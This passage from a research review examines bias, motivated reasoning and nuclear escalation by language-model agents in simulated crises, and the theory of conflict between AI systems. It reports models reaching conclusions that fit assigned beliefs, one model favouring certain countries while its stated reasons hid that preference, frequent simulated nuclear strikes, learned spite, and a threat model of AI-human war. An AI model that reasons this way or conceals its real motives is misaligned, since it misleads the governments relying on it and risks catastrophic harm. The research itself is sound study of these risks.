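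Uncertainty about which method is right explains only part of this effect. Yang tested this by giving GLM clearer instructions in the runs with the harmful exposure. At first, GLM found harm in 12 per cent of the vaccine runs. This rose to 28 per cent when the prompt specified exactly which effect to measure, and to 46 per cent when it also labelled the misleading variables as coming after the exposure. The rate for alcohol was 100 per cent throughout, so more than half of the original gap remained.

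### Assigned beliefs

Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, assigned beliefs to agents instead of measuring them. One question the agents studied was whether immigration reduces public support for the welfare state. In a short paragraph, the researchers told each agent, built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, that it was either for or against immigration. They then gave all the agents the same survey data and told them to analyse it rigorously, without asking for a particular result. Each agent fitted 100 statistical models over ten rounds and chose one to report.

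Language-model agents with pro-immigration beliefs tended to report that immigration raised support for the welfare state, while those with anti-immigration beliefs tended to report that it lowered support. The gap between the two groups was 72 per cent as large as the gap between human research teams with opposing views who had analysed the same data. The gap between the agents was close to zero in the first round, but it grew as they used earlier results to decide what to try next, and grew again when they chose which result to report.

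Two agents found nearly the same small negative association, but one treated it as evidence that immigration lowers support, while the other wrote that the method "likely suffers from cross-country confounds" and looked for a different method. Miao and colleagues also scrambled the data so that immigration had no relationship with attitudes. The two groups still reached opposing conclusions, though the gap between them was only about two-fifths as large as with the original data.

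The instruction to be rigorous therefore did not make the agents impartial. Since every agent received it, the experiment can't show whether they would have been more biased without it. The bias was hard to see in the finished reports. An AI reviewer passed 86 per cent of them, and in a sample of 40 checked by human experts, most of the experts found no major error in 31. A government that read only an agent's final assessment would have little chance of noticing that the way it had briefed the agent had influenced the answer. However, these agents were studying immigration, coffee, social media and gut bacteria, and none was working in a crisis.

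### Us and them

*Generative language models exhibit social identity biases* (Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues, 2024) had 77 models complete sentences that began "We are" or "They are", and used a separate program to classify the sentences as positive, neutral or negative. Of the 56 models that could simply continue the text, 52 were more positive about "we" and 50 were more negative about "they". Overall, the odds of a positive sentence were 93 per cent higher for "we", and the odds of a negative one were 115 per cent higher for "they". In samples of human writing from the web, the corresponding figures were 68 and 70 per cent.

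The bias was generally weaker in models trained to follow instructions or match human preferences. It also depended heavily on a model's training text. When Hu and colleagues trained some older models further on posts by American partisans, the odds of a negative sentence went from 83 per cent higher for "they" than for "we" to 550 per cent higher.

This result shows that models absorb the way people write about their own groups and others. But the models had no side, and "they" in these sentences did not refer to an opponent, so the result doesn't show that an agent playing a country will overrate its own army or think less of a rival's offers.

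*Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas* (Kang, Moon and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing how models judge a rival. The researchers gave long fictional life stories, written as interviews, to models that had not gone through post-training, and had the models answer surveys as Democrats or Republicans. Real partisans overestimate how willing the other party is to subvert democracy and how extreme its views of them are. Models with life stories reproduced such errors at close to the size seen in people, and models with only a short list of personal details did so less well.

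This is the spiral model's error, but the researchers deliberately used methods that made the models imitate people's errors. The result suggests that a leader described in detail in a simulated crisis might misjudge its rivals more than one described briefly, which would be easy to test.

Fitoussi's blog test was set in a crisis, but it is so small that its results are only a hint. In one scenario, a strike would kill as many enemy civilians as it saved of the country's own. Claude Sonnet 5.5 played both sides, with the same wording for each. It struck China in 10 of 12 trials when playing the United States, but never struck the United States when playing China. It struck Iran in all 12 trials when playing Israel, but never struck Israel when playing Iran.

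The model therefore favored particular countries rather than whichever side it was playing. Its explanations did not mention this preference. When it played the United States, it argued that a strike was proportionate because it would cause as much harm as it prevented, but when it played China, it gave the same reason for finding a strike hard to justify. Claude Haiku 5.5 showed the same pattern, but more weakly.

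### Losses and failing courses

In Payne's games, GPT-5.2 launched a nuclear strike on the last turn. Prospect theory predicts that people will gamble to avoid a loss, and the strike looks like such a gamble, but a player that weighed gains and losses equally might also have launched it.

Separating the effect of framing from a general liking for risk requires describing the same final outcomes in two ways. Suppose a government has 100 units. It can settle a war and keep 50, or fight on with an 80 per cent chance of keeping only 30 and a 20 per cent chance of keeping everything. Described this way, settling is a certain loss of 50. The same choice can be described as a gain if the government starts with 30 and can either gain 20 for certain or take a 20 per cent chance of gaining 70. A consistent agent would choose the same way both times. Prospect theory predicts that people will often gamble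 in the first case and settle in the second. An agent that did the same would share the human pattern, while one that gambled in both cases would simply like risk.

Leaders may also persist with a failing policy because they have already committed to it. The debating models similarly became more confident when they met counter-arguments. Hong likewise found that models doing research tasks relied on their first attempts.

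Other experiments suggest the opposite. In *When Identity Skews Debate* (2025), groups of five agents debated questions from standard benchmarks. Across four models and three sets of questions, the agents usually gave in to their peers more than they clung to their own answers, although one small model did the reverse on one set. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) cites earlier studies with both kinds of result. In some, models gave way to confident challengers, and in others they corrected themselves poorly without outside feedback.

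The agents' roles may explain much of the difference. An agent working with colleagues to find the right answer has a reason to listen to them, while a debater is assigned to defend one side. If so, agents that play rival governments should behave more like the debaters. But neither experiment gave a model an earlier investment to justify, so they measured how firmly models held their positions and not whether models would keep investing in a failing plan.

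### Does "motivated" fit a system that may be playing a role?

The leaders Lebow studied misread their opponents because they needed their own challenge to succeed. Yang uses "motivated reasoning" differently, to mean analysis that protects a conclusion the agent already expected. Claude expected the vaccine to be safe, but nothing in the experiment suggests that it needed this to be true. Yang's finding is closer to the habit Jervis described of fitting evidence to an existing belief, which people can do without wanting the belief to be true.

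The case against calling models "motivated" is strongest where researchers assign no role. In *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, Pate, He and colleagues (2026) repeated four experiments in which 8,558 people had taken part. The original experiments had tried to make Americans reason either as loyal partisans or as careful judges, for example by telling them that they would have to justify their party affiliation. Ten models without an assigned identity did not respond as people had, and no model's answers correlated strongly with the human ones. In 18 of the 40 combinations of model and study, however, the models gave too few answers to compare. The difference from people is also what one would expect of a system that has no party to defend.

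When researchers assign a role, a partial answer may be what they asked for. Cho, Hoyle and Hermstrüwer (2025), in *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law*, had models summarise 200 Swiss court decisions as a judge, a prosecutor or a lawyer for one side. In a first check with OpenAI's o1, a second model scored the summaries for bias from 0 to 10, based on what they left out. The judge's summaries averaged about 6.5, and those of the lawyers for one side averaged about half a point more. The prosecutor's summaries, for which the prompt required weighing evidence on both sides, scored only 0.15 points above the judge's. Cho and colleagues still found that summaries tended to favour the assigned role even when the prompt called for balance. But the prompts for defence and private lawyers had asked for arguments that supported the client, and a human lawyer who wrote such a summary would be doing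 her job rather than deceiving herself.

*Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that giving a model a persona is an experimental condition and doesn't show that the model has a stable identity or beliefs.

Role-playing doesn't easily explain all of these results. Miao and colleagues asked their agents for rigorous analysis, not advocacy, and the agents still searched selectively. Role-playing could still account for this if a model playing an opponent of immigration imitates how such researchers work, including their mistakes. It explains Fitoussi's result less well, because Claude's choices didn't match the roles it was given and its reasons changed to suit them.

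An overconfident agent makes it just as hard for a rival government to reach a deal whether the agent wants to win or is playing the part of someone who does. But the remedy depends on which it is. Jervis thought that people keep motivated errors even after someone points them out, whereas a bias that comes from a role might disappear when the same model reads the same evidence as a neutral adviser or as the other side. Nobody could have got an unbiased answer from Galtieri by asking him to switch roles, but it is easy to run a model again in a different one.

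An experiment could also test for motive in Lebow's sense. Experimenters would give two agents the same intelligence on whether a rival will fight, then tell one that its government will fall unless it confronts the rival and the other that nothing depends on the decision. If the first agent gave a lower chance of the rival fighting than the second did, the need to act would have affected its stated judgement. Readings of its internal activity, like those Wu and Shi took, might help show whether it still expected a fight and was only playing a leader who didn't.

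## What causes the escalation seen in simulations?

Nearly all of Payne's games reached the level of tactical nuclear use, while the models in League and Dawson's wargame kept finding ways out of the crisis until one side was given a goal. Models may learn to escalate from their training texts or from post-training. The design of a game may also lead them to escalate, and some escalation may come from random sampling or the wording of a prompt.

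### What models learn from books about strategy

Panda and Reddie (2026) argue in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* that we should expect models trained on published strategy to escalate. The classic works on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats, commitment and resolve. Strategists have written much less about keeping a conventional war from turning nuclear, ending a nuclear war after a few strikes, or accepting defeat when the alternative is a general nuclear war. Governments also exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons in public statements, because a threat deters only if the opponent believes it. Officials discuss their doubts in private, so models can't learn from those discussions.

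If models took such statements at face value, they should overestimate how far rivals will go. In Payne's games, Gemini tended to do this, but Claude showed little bias either way and GPT-5.2 tended to underestimate its rivals. All three models had probably learned from much the same strategic literature, so that literature alone can't explain these differences. It could still explain what the models had in common, such as never making a concession. The forecasts are also a weak test because the rivals were language models too. If all of them had learned to escalate from the same books, each would have been right to expect escalation.

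The literature is less one-sided than Panda and Reddie suggest. They list Jervis among writers on threats and resolve, but much of his work is about how threats backfire. Claude had evidently learned from some of that work, since it described one of Payne's crises as a "classic security dilemma spiral".

Jacquelyn Schneider, who worked with Rivera and Lamparth on their studies, also suspects that the training text causes the escalation. "It's almost like the AI understands escalation, but not de-escalation," she told Politico, according to The Decoder. She added that her team doesn't really know why.

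### Does post-training restrain models?

Payne thinks post-training made GPT-5.2 more restrained, but that the prospect of certain defeat could overcome this restraint. Human raters reward answers that seem helpful, harmless and honest, so a model may learn to avoid aggressive choices even in a game where aggression would win. GPT-5.2's actions averaged 78 points on Payne's escalation scale in games without a deadline and 200 in games with one. Claude's and Gemini's averages stayed between 180 and 198.

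Panda and Reddie get this hypothesis backwards when they describe it as an explanation of "escalation-happy patterns". Payne does suggest that training may have made escalation easier for models to learn than giving in, but he doesn't attribute this to human ratings.

The best evidence that post-training restrains models comes from Rivera and colleagues. GPT-4-Base, the only model they tested without post-training, launched by far the most nuclear attacks. But its average escalation score was no higher than GPT-3.5's, so post-training may have prevented nuclear attacks without reducing other kinds of escalation.

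A lack of safety training evidently doesn't always lead to frequent nuclear attacks. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) later ran a simplified version of Rivera's neutral scenario with a small model from the French company Mistral. They expected it to escalate faster than Rivera's models because it had little safety training, but it averaged 0.08 nuclear actions per nation, or about 0.6 per simulation, half of GPT-3.5's rate and far below GPT-4-Base's.

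Post-training also differs between companies. Claude and Gemini had been post-trained too, and both used nuclear weapons readily in Payne's games. Payne accepts that nobody outside OpenAI can prove what caused GPT-5.2's restraint, which might come from the underlying model rather than from post-training.

Some differences between models seem to persist across games. Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros had earlier recorded nearly 32,000 decisions by older models in repeated prisoner's dilemmas. Google's model exploited cooperative opponents, while OpenAI's models kept cooperating even when this badly hurt their results. Payne sees a close resemblance between this behavior and how the newer models played his nuclear game. If he is right, the rules of that game can't be the only reason the newer models behaved so differently from one another.

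### Goals and rules

League and Dawson suspect that escalation depends more on the game than on the model. In their wargame, two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue, faced a crisis over a long-standing border dispute. The players set their own aims and described their moves in their own words. In the first version, they carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. League and Dawson then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. The players used nuclear weapons only when League and Dawson also told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms.

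That sequence suggests the goal was the cause, but League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. They also never gave Red the goal without the new weapons, so the two may have mattered only in combination. Their results are even harder to compare with Payne's, because his players had assigned goals and also chose from a fixed menu of actions. League and Dawson say they can't tell which of these differences mattered.

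Payne's briefings did much more than set a goal. He made one side the aggressor in every game, and in one scenario he told the models that backing down would cause allies to defect. In the games between a rising and a declining power, the models always reasoned that "this opportunity may not come again", which Payne counts as support for a theory about such rivalries. But Claude, in its private reasoning, attributed these words to the scenario, so the models may only have been repeating what they had read.

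The rules also gave the players little reason to compromise, since they could not end a game with a treaty. Nuclear strikes destroyed armies, but territory normally decided who won, and one side's gain was always the other's loss. Players that cared only about winning therefore had no deal that both would prefer to fighting.

The menu of actions makes the high rate of nuclear use less surprising. Of its 30 actions, 21 were forms of escalation, and 6 of these were at the tactical nuclear level or above. A player that chose at random would pick one of those six 20 per cent of the time, and would have a better than 99 per cent chance of doing so at least once in a game of average length, which had about 32 choices. But the number of options at each level can't explain why Payne's models never made concessions, since a random player would make them in more than a quarter of its choices.

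Payne also gave each player a leader to imitate. The profile of "Premier Beta" described an unpredictable, cunning man whose decisions were "intuitive with bravado". Payne compares Gemini's statements about using unpredictability as a tool to Schelling's idea that seeming irrational can be an advantage. But Gemini's output once described its own style as "intuitive with bravado", a phrase taken directly from the profile.

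The profile can't be the whole explanation, because the models used it differently. Gemini treated unpredictability as a strategy in 29 per cent of its turns and Claude in 14 per cent. GPT-5.2 never did, although it also played Premier Beta in some games. Payne argues that the briefings did not determine the results, since models with the same briefings behaved differently and kept their own styles whichever side they played. This is a good argument about the differences between models, but all the briefings were similarly urgent, so it doesn't show how much the models would have escalated with calmer ones.

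Computer-assisted wargames may encourage escalation whoever is playing, since they seem to have done so before language models played them. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) cites a hypothesis by Emery (2021) that highly abstract, computer-assisted games lead to more escalation because they hide the moral consequences of war. In a policy brief, Stanford HAI says a 2021 study found that heavily automated games were more likely to lead to nuclear use.

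Matlin attributes some escalation to language models acting as referees. This effect may have influenced Rivera's simulations, but it can't explain Payne's results, because his program calculated the outcomes from fixed rules. Researchers could check for it by giving the same moves to several referees, including people, and comparing what they decide.

### Randomness and wording

A language model usually picks each word partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks the less likely words. Elbaum and Panter ran ten simulations at each of three temperatures. They also ran ten with each of three additions to the prompt, all at the highest temperature.

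| Version | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1, original prompt | 6.37 | – |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Added a summary of research on escalation | about 5.9 | 8% |
| Asked to plan for unintended reactions | 4.61 | 28% |
| Asked to consider de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

The escalation score still rose in every version, reaching 11.1 by the last day with the original settings, 6.7 at the lowest temperature and 6.5 with the prompt to consider de-escalation.

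Randomness can raise the average score even if the model has no tendency to escalate. Rivera's scale, which Elbaum and Panter also used, adds 60 points for a nuclear attack but subtracts only 2 for de-escalation. Suppose that, without randomness, a model would always choose posturing, worth 4 points. If randomness makes it launch a nuclear attack in 2 per cent of its choices and de-escalate in another 2 per cent, its average rises from 4 to 5. The other nations may then respond to the attack, which raises the score further.

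Lowering the temperature makes a model choose its most likely action more often, which won't make it more peaceful if that action is an attack. Temperature also can't explain the differences between models in the 2025 benchmark of foreign-policy decisions, where all the models used the same setting. Rivera and colleagues ran Llama-2-Chat at a temperature of 0.5 and their other models at 1, so Llama might have looked more aggressive if it had also run at 1.

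The research summary had a small effect. In fewer than 50 words, it warned the nations that adversaries may see offensive weapons as threatening and misread what others do. If the nations had been escalating because they didn't realise how threatening they looked, as the spiral model proposes, this reminder should have helped more. Similar reminders had little effect on people in Bell and Quek's surveys. Asking the language model for de-escalation strategies worked much better, which suggests that it could produce them but seldom did so unprompted. However, the summary came at the end of a prompt of about 1,800 words, where it might have little influence on a small model.

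Elbaum and Panter call their choice of model a "hard test" because a model with little safety training should be difficult to restrain. That argument is reasonable for prompts, and a stronger model might follow an instruction to consider de-escalation even more closely. But if a stronger model assigns a higher probability to its top choice, sampling will change that choice less often, and lowering the temperature will have less effect.

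The experiment also used only Rivera's neutral scenario, with no invasion or final deadline. Elbaum and Panter acknowledge that they didn't measure whether the more peaceful nations still achieved their aims. A prompt that restrains a nation facing a frightened neighbour could leave it unprepared for an aggressive one.

Scale AI tested eight newer models on its nuclear benchmark and reports that sentences meant to increase the pressure for a nuclear strike significantly changed the answers of only three. But those sentences describe a danger, while Elbaum and Panter's prompt asks the model to think about de-escalation, so strong models might still respond to it.

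Models are also inconsistent. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) cites Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) for "troubling inconsistencies in crisis decision-making". Inconsistency matters most in studies that count whether a game ever reached nuclear use, since one unusual choice is enough. It does not by itself make a model more aggressive on average.

### Do models treat the crisis as a game?

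A model that recognises a test might use nuclear weapons as freely as people do in a board game. League and Dawson note that even human wargames give players an unrealistically strong bias towards action. In Payne's games, Claude's private reasoning referred to what "the scenario explicitly states" and to "my role as aggressor", so it seems to have recognised that it was following a script. This doesn't show that Claude would have been more careful in a crisis it treated as real. To find out, researchers could present the same crisis once as an exercise and once in realistic diplomatic cables, and check whether the model treated the cables as real.

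Models may also repeat history instead of responding to the game. In League and Dawson's Napoleonic wargames, France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever the situation on the map. Payne loosely based the two states in his games on the United States and the Soviet Union between about 1958 and 1962. But models that were repeating the Cold War would have avoided nuclear war, so repetition is a poor explanation of what happened.

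### An experiment to separate the causes

League and Dawson propose a few hundred runs with one version of one model in one scenario, varying whether players have an assigned goal and whether they choose from a menu. A larger experiment could test the other explanations.

Researchers would start with an open model that had not gone through post-training. They would train one copy further on writing about threats and another on equally long accounts of crises that ended in a settlement. They would then duplicate both copies and give the duplicates the same post-training. Each of the four models would play with and without a goal of winning the dispute, with a menu of moves and with free-form moves, and at temperatures of 0 and 1, for a total of 32 combinations.

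Each combination would use the same 30 rewordings of the briefing, one per game, for a total of 960 games. Differences in wording would affect every combination equally, and the rewordings would also keep the games at temperature 0 from being nearly identical. Comparing 480 games with the other 480 would test each cause, with a margin of error of about 6 percentage points for the difference in how often nuclear weapons were used.

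Testing every combination would also reveal causes that have a large effect only together. Suppose 5 per cent of games ended in nuclear use with neither a goal nor a menu, 10 per cent with either one alone and 70 per cent with both. An experiment that added each one only on its own would make both look almost harmless.

Someone has to decide what free-form moves achieve. If a language model did this only in the free-form games, the researchers would be changing both the format and the way results are decided. They could instead have people match each free-form move to the nearest action on the menu and use the same program to calculate the results in every game.

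To find out whether escalation reflects a bias, researchers would also need to know what the players believed. Each player would have to forecast its opponent's next move before choosing its own, and the opponents would have to follow rules known to the researchers. Running the same simulation more times would not be enough, because a biased model, which League and Dawson compare to a scale with a butcher's thumb on it, can give a precise answer that is still wrong.

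If the assigned goal caused most of the escalation, the models would mainly have been following instructions. That would not be a cognitive bias unless they also misjudged what force would achieve. League and Dawson think the earlier studies would then have measured the games' set-up more than the models.

If the training text caused the escalation, the model's forecasts would show what kind of effect it had. A model trained on writing about threats might escalate because it consistently expected too much aggression, which would be a cognitive bias. If its forecasts were accurate and it still escalated more, it would have learned a preference for force. Post-training could also change a model's preferences, its expectations or both. Payne's games can't show which of these explains GPT-5.2's restraint.

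Random errors are not a bias because they lean in no particular direction, but they can still be dangerous if one of them is a decision to launch a nuclear strike. A government could guard against them more easily than against a bias by asking the model the same question several times and treating disagreement among the answers as a warning.

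## What did AI conflict agendas take from rationalist models?

Research programmes on conflict between AI systems predate the wargame experiments with language models. One of the earliest, Jesse Clifton's *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, starts from Fearon's work. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a UK charity that tries to reduce the risk of extreme suffering from advanced AI, published it in January 2020. Clifton asks how to prevent "catastrophic failures of cooperation" among AI systems powerful enough to change the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.

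### What the 2020 agenda borrowed

Clifton lists private information, commitment problems and indivisible stakes as the most plausible reasons for rational agents to go to war, then uses an example to set aside indivisible stakes. Two countries dispute a territory that they can't divide, but both trust a simulator that calculates each side's chance of winning a war. They can draw lots with those odds instead of fighting. In the running example, the draw would be worth 60 to A and 40 to B, compared with 50 and 30 from war.

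The example assumes that the countries "agree on the probability" of each side winning, but a falsely optimistic country might not agree. If A still put its chance of winning at 0.75 after seeing the simulator's figure of 0.6, it would expect 65 from a real war and refuse a draw worth 60. In discussing a bargaining model by Fey and Ramsay, the agenda notes that it isn't clear how bargaining would go without a common prior and an agreed way of estimating who would win. One remedy it suggests is to let a third party that both sides trust make the estimate from public data.

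Much of the agenda is about abilities that machines could have and governments don't. An AI system might let a rival inspect its program, or build a successor that has to keep a promise. These abilities could help with private information and commitment problems, the two causes of war on Fearon's list that Clifton retains.

Another proposal, the surrogate goal, is meant to make threats less harmful. Suppose a target that gives in to a threat loses 5 and the threatener gains 5. If the target refuses and the threatener carries out the threat, the target loses 10 and the threatener loses 2. Now suppose the target appoints a representative that cares about something the target doesn't value, the surrogate, and responds to threats against it exactly as it would to threats against what the target does value. If the threatener would lose only 1.9 by carrying out a threat against the surrogate, it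 will prefer to threaten that. If the representative then refuses and the threatener carries out the threat, the target loses nothing instead of 10. But the threatener has to believe that the representative will respond this way, so the scheme depends on one side judging the other correctly.

### Where the agenda allowed for error

Clifton warns in the introduction that AI systems or their operators "will not necessarily be well-modeled as rational agents". Humans may make some decisions, and systems trained by evolution-like methods may follow rules of thumb instead of pursuing a consistent goal.

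The agenda takes its evidence about human behaviour mainly from bargaining experiments. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. Standard theory predicts that the second player will accept any positive amount, but people often refuse offers they consider unfair. Clifton asks whether AI systems that learn by interacting with one another would acquire similar habits, and whether behavioural game theory would then predict their actions better than classical game theory. He also asks how people behave when they deal with machines. For example, people usually assume that other players think less far ahead than they do, but they may not assume this about a computer.

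Refusing an unfair offer may be a preference rather than a mistake, so these questions only partly concern misperception. The agenda's section on the limits of reasoning is more relevant. A real system can't work out everything that follows from what it knows or consider every possible hypothesis, so it may plan with a model of the world that leaves out the truth. Clifton thinks a rational agent that suspected this would hesitate to bind itself to a policy. Such limits can cause misperception, but the agenda gives no reason to expect the errors to be biased towards hostility or optimism.

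Clifton also concedes that the agenda's formal tools may be "of limited use in understanding TAI [transformative AI] systems that are actually developed". The agenda did propose experiments with the technology of the time, mostly systems that learn simple games by trial and error.

### Mistaken beliefs about an opponent

Clifton soon wrote about misperception directly. *Weak identifiability and its consequences in strategic settings* (February 2021) begins by suggesting that false beliefs could lead to catastrophic conflict, as when one side mistakes a serious nuclear threat for a bluff. It then shows how such a belief could survive any amount of evidence.

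Suppose a player in an ultimatum game over 100 always refuses offers below 20. The player may dislike unfairness, or may want a reputation for toughness that will bring better offers later. An observer can tell that the two motives together are worth 20, but not whether dislike of unfairness accounts for 15 of this or only 5. The observer then has to make the player an offer in a final game, when reputation no longer matters. The player will accept anything over 15 in the first case and anything over 5 in the second.

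An observer who is 90 per cent sure that reputation is the main motive will offer just over 5. This earns the observer 0.9 × 95 = 85.5 on average, while an offer of just over 15, which the player would certainly accept, earns 85. If the observer is wrong, the player refuses and both get nothing. Watching more of the earlier games wouldn't have helped, because the player would have refused the same offers under either explanation. The observer has misperceived the player without making an error of reasoning. As remedies, Clifton suggests choosing an AI system's starting beliefs carefully and making sure it can weigh many explanations at once.

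A month later, *Collaborative game specification* (Clifton, 2021) pointed out that real agents "may not make decisions according to game-theoretic models", and that those that do may use different ones. The paper illustrates the danger with the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. Each agent sees the payoffs with some random error, and if both rely on their own view, they crash a quarter of the time. Clifton proposes that they report their views to each other, average them and use the result to agree on what each will do. They would refuse if the reports were too far apart, since a large gap suggests that one of them is lying.

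Averaging the two sides' estimates could cancel out some false optimism. If A puts its chance of winning at 0.75 and B puts A's chance at 0.5, the average is 0.625, close to the true 0.6. But a split on that basis would give A 62.5, less than the 65 it still expects from war. To accept, A would have to trust the average more than its own estimate. It has reason to do so if it knows its estimates contain random errors, but not if it is sure of its own strength.

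The paper also warns that a shared model can be wrong. Two agents that both underestimate the chance of a false alarm might agree to keep nuclear weapons on hair-trigger alert.

### Why capable systems might still fight

In 2022, Clifton, Sammy Martin and Anthony DiGiovanni published a series of posts on conflict between AGIs, meaning AI systems at least as generally capable as humans. One post, Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, calls a conflict costly if there is some other outcome that all the agents involved would prefer. It treats "rational and intelligent" agents as expected utility maximisers, which choose whatever brings the best results on average given their beliefs. It then lists the causes of costly conflict between such agents, and Clifton believes the list is "exhaustive, except for a few implausible edge cases".

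Clifton lists private information and the inability to make binding commitments as causes of conflict, and adds miscoordination, which can happen even when a peaceful outcome is available and no one has private information. In the 2020 agenda's version of Chicken, a driver who goes straight while the other swerves gains 1, and the other loses 1. If both swerve, neither gains or loses, and if both go straight, each loses 10. Going straight is the better choice for a driver who thinks the other is more than 90 per cent likely to swerve, so if both drivers think this, they crash.

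The list therefore allows for misperception. An expected utility maximiser has to act sensibly on its beliefs about its opponent, but those beliefs may be false. The post doesn't examine whether such errors would tend to go in one direction. The list also doesn't clearly cover two systems that have the same evidence about a war but analyse it differently, since neither is hiding anything.

Capable systems could avoid some conflicts in ways humans can't. For example, they could exchange copies of themselves for inspection, with the copies reporting back only what both sides needed to know to reach a deal. Clifton gives several reasons why they might still fail. A system might fall behind its rivals while making itself easier to inspect, or be too complex for anyone to check. Early AGIs might also be able to start a destructive war before they could inspect a rival's workings, design a successor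 or reflect on their own thinking well enough to foresee a conflict. In that case, Clifton writes, they "may not be much better than humans" at solving problems of information and commitment. This failure is mainly a lack of tools for reaching agreement, and an AGI that had those tools could still overestimate its chances.

The post discusses human biases as something an AI system could pick up in training. A system that learns what people want by watching them may copy biases that make them more prone to conflict than they would like to be. It may also mistake a bias for a goal. For example, people in negotiations often assume that whatever one side gains the other must lose, which psychologists call the fixed-pie error. To an observer, this can look like spite. A person might drop the assumption on learning that both sides could gain, but a system that had learned spite would still favor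 outcomes in which its rival loses.

Spite narrows the bargaining range. If A cared half as much about reducing B's winnings as about increasing its own, the least it would accept in the running example would rise from 50 to about 57. Clifton thinks training could also produce spite directly by rewarding agents for beating their opponents instead of for doing well.

### Other agendas

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, which Allan Dafoe and colleagues published in December 2020, is broader than Clifton's agenda and less concerned with war. It divides the subject into understanding, communication, commitment and institutions. Understanding includes predicting what others will do and working out what they believe and want. Dafoe and colleagues treat this as a skill that AI systems need to acquire, so they don't assume that agents already understand each other correctly. But a more skilled system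 could still be biased, as experienced diplomats are.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, the 2025 report that Clifton helped write, keeps the rationalist causes of conflict, including commitment problems and differences in information, among its risk factors. It also lists selection pressures, through which AI systems may acquire undesirable dispositions from competition or from human data. The report cites the wargame experiments with language models, which had not yet been run when the first agendas came out, so it combines bargaining theory with evidence about how real systems behave.

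In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies the bargaining model to conflict between people and AI systems with broadly human abilities. He argues that the standard causes of war would be especially strong between them. Each side would struggle to estimate the other's strength, because AI capabilities are hard to measure and nobody can easily read an AI system's intentions from its internal workings. AI systems might also become much stronger very quickly, which would give humanity the same reason to fight early as B in the ten-year dispute.

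Goldstein adds that AI systems and humans might analyse the same information differently. Fearon had set aside such disagreements as a matter of bounded rationality, but Goldstein counts them among the information failures that can lead to war.

Goldstein also describes the danger of lacking shared focal points, which are limits that both sides find obvious without discussing them, such as the line between conventional and nuclear weapons. Goldstein suggests making AI systems more similar to humans, which should help with both problems. But it might also give them human biases, such as a tendency to overrate themselves. Goldstein's other proposals include better measurement of AI capabilities, limits on their growth and a role for AI systems in democratic institutions.

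### Agreements that don't depend on sensible demands

The Center on Long-Term Risk's current theoretical work concerns safe Pareto improvements, a more general version of surrogate goals. According to the Center's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed surrogate goals in unpublished work there in 2016. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2022) asked whether players who send representatives to bargain for them could change the representatives' instructions so that nobody could end up worse off. They wanted a guarantee that didn't depend on estimating how the representatives would play.

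DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, which the Center published in April 2026, describes a safe Pareto improvement as a change that makes all parties better off "regardless of their original strategies". In one example, two AI systems negotiate over the values of a successor. A demands a 50 per cent share, while B demands 80 per cent and will set off a doomsday device if A refuses. Under a safe Pareto improvement, both make the same demands but agree that if the talks fail, each will try to seize control without using the device. This avoids the worst outcome even though they still have no deal.

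Simulated war reappears in this agenda as another such fallback, and false optimism does less damage here than in the 2020 example. Suppose A thinks it would win a war with probability 0.75, B thinks A's chance is 0.5, and their talks have failed. If both trust the simulator to imitate a real war, A expects a payoff of 75 from a simulated war and 65 from a real one, while B expects 50 and 40. Both therefore prefer the simulation. They only have to commit, before they see the simulator's odds, to accepting the result.

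Each side still has to decide whether to take part, and that decision depends on what it believes about the other. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, worked out conditions under which rational agents would take part. One condition is that an agent doesn't expect rivals who stay out of the arrangement to bargain harder to punish it for joining. An agent that overestimated its rival's hostility might expect such punishment. A side that knows conflict will be less destructive may also demand more, so its rival will want proof that it hasn't raised its demands.

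### Has the Center turned to real models?

DiGiovanni expects advanced AI systems to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but worries that early systems or the people in charge of them might rule them out by mistake. For example, two systems might each commit a successor to demanding 60 per cent of a resource before either could see what the other had done. The agenda therefore includes tests of whether current language models recommend rash commitments, fail to consider alternatives before a high-stakes decision or make clear mistakes when reasoning about the other side's incentives. The tests would start with ordinary chats, move on to negotiations between agents and eventually use richer settings such as Project Kahn, a simulation of nuclear crises.

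The plan's test for overconfidence checks whether models can identify which questions about safe Pareto improvements experts have settled. A model could pass it and still overestimate its chance of winning a war. DiGiovanni keeps the tests narrow because trying to change how models bargain in general could have harmful side effects. He also expects clear failures to be rare and doubts how much we can learn about future models from current ones. *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (2026) describes his first attempts at the tests and invites collaborators.

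The Center's other main programme has moved further towards experiments, and studies how language models acquire personas with malicious traits such as spitefulness, sadism and punitiveness. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) describes this as the Center's empirical agenda and safe Pareto improvements as its conceptual one. The Center settled on these two agendas during 2025, after Clifton stepped down as executive director in January. Six of the eight research fellows who started in June 2026 were working on personas and one on safe Pareto improvements, according to the Center's *Summer Update 2026* (2026).

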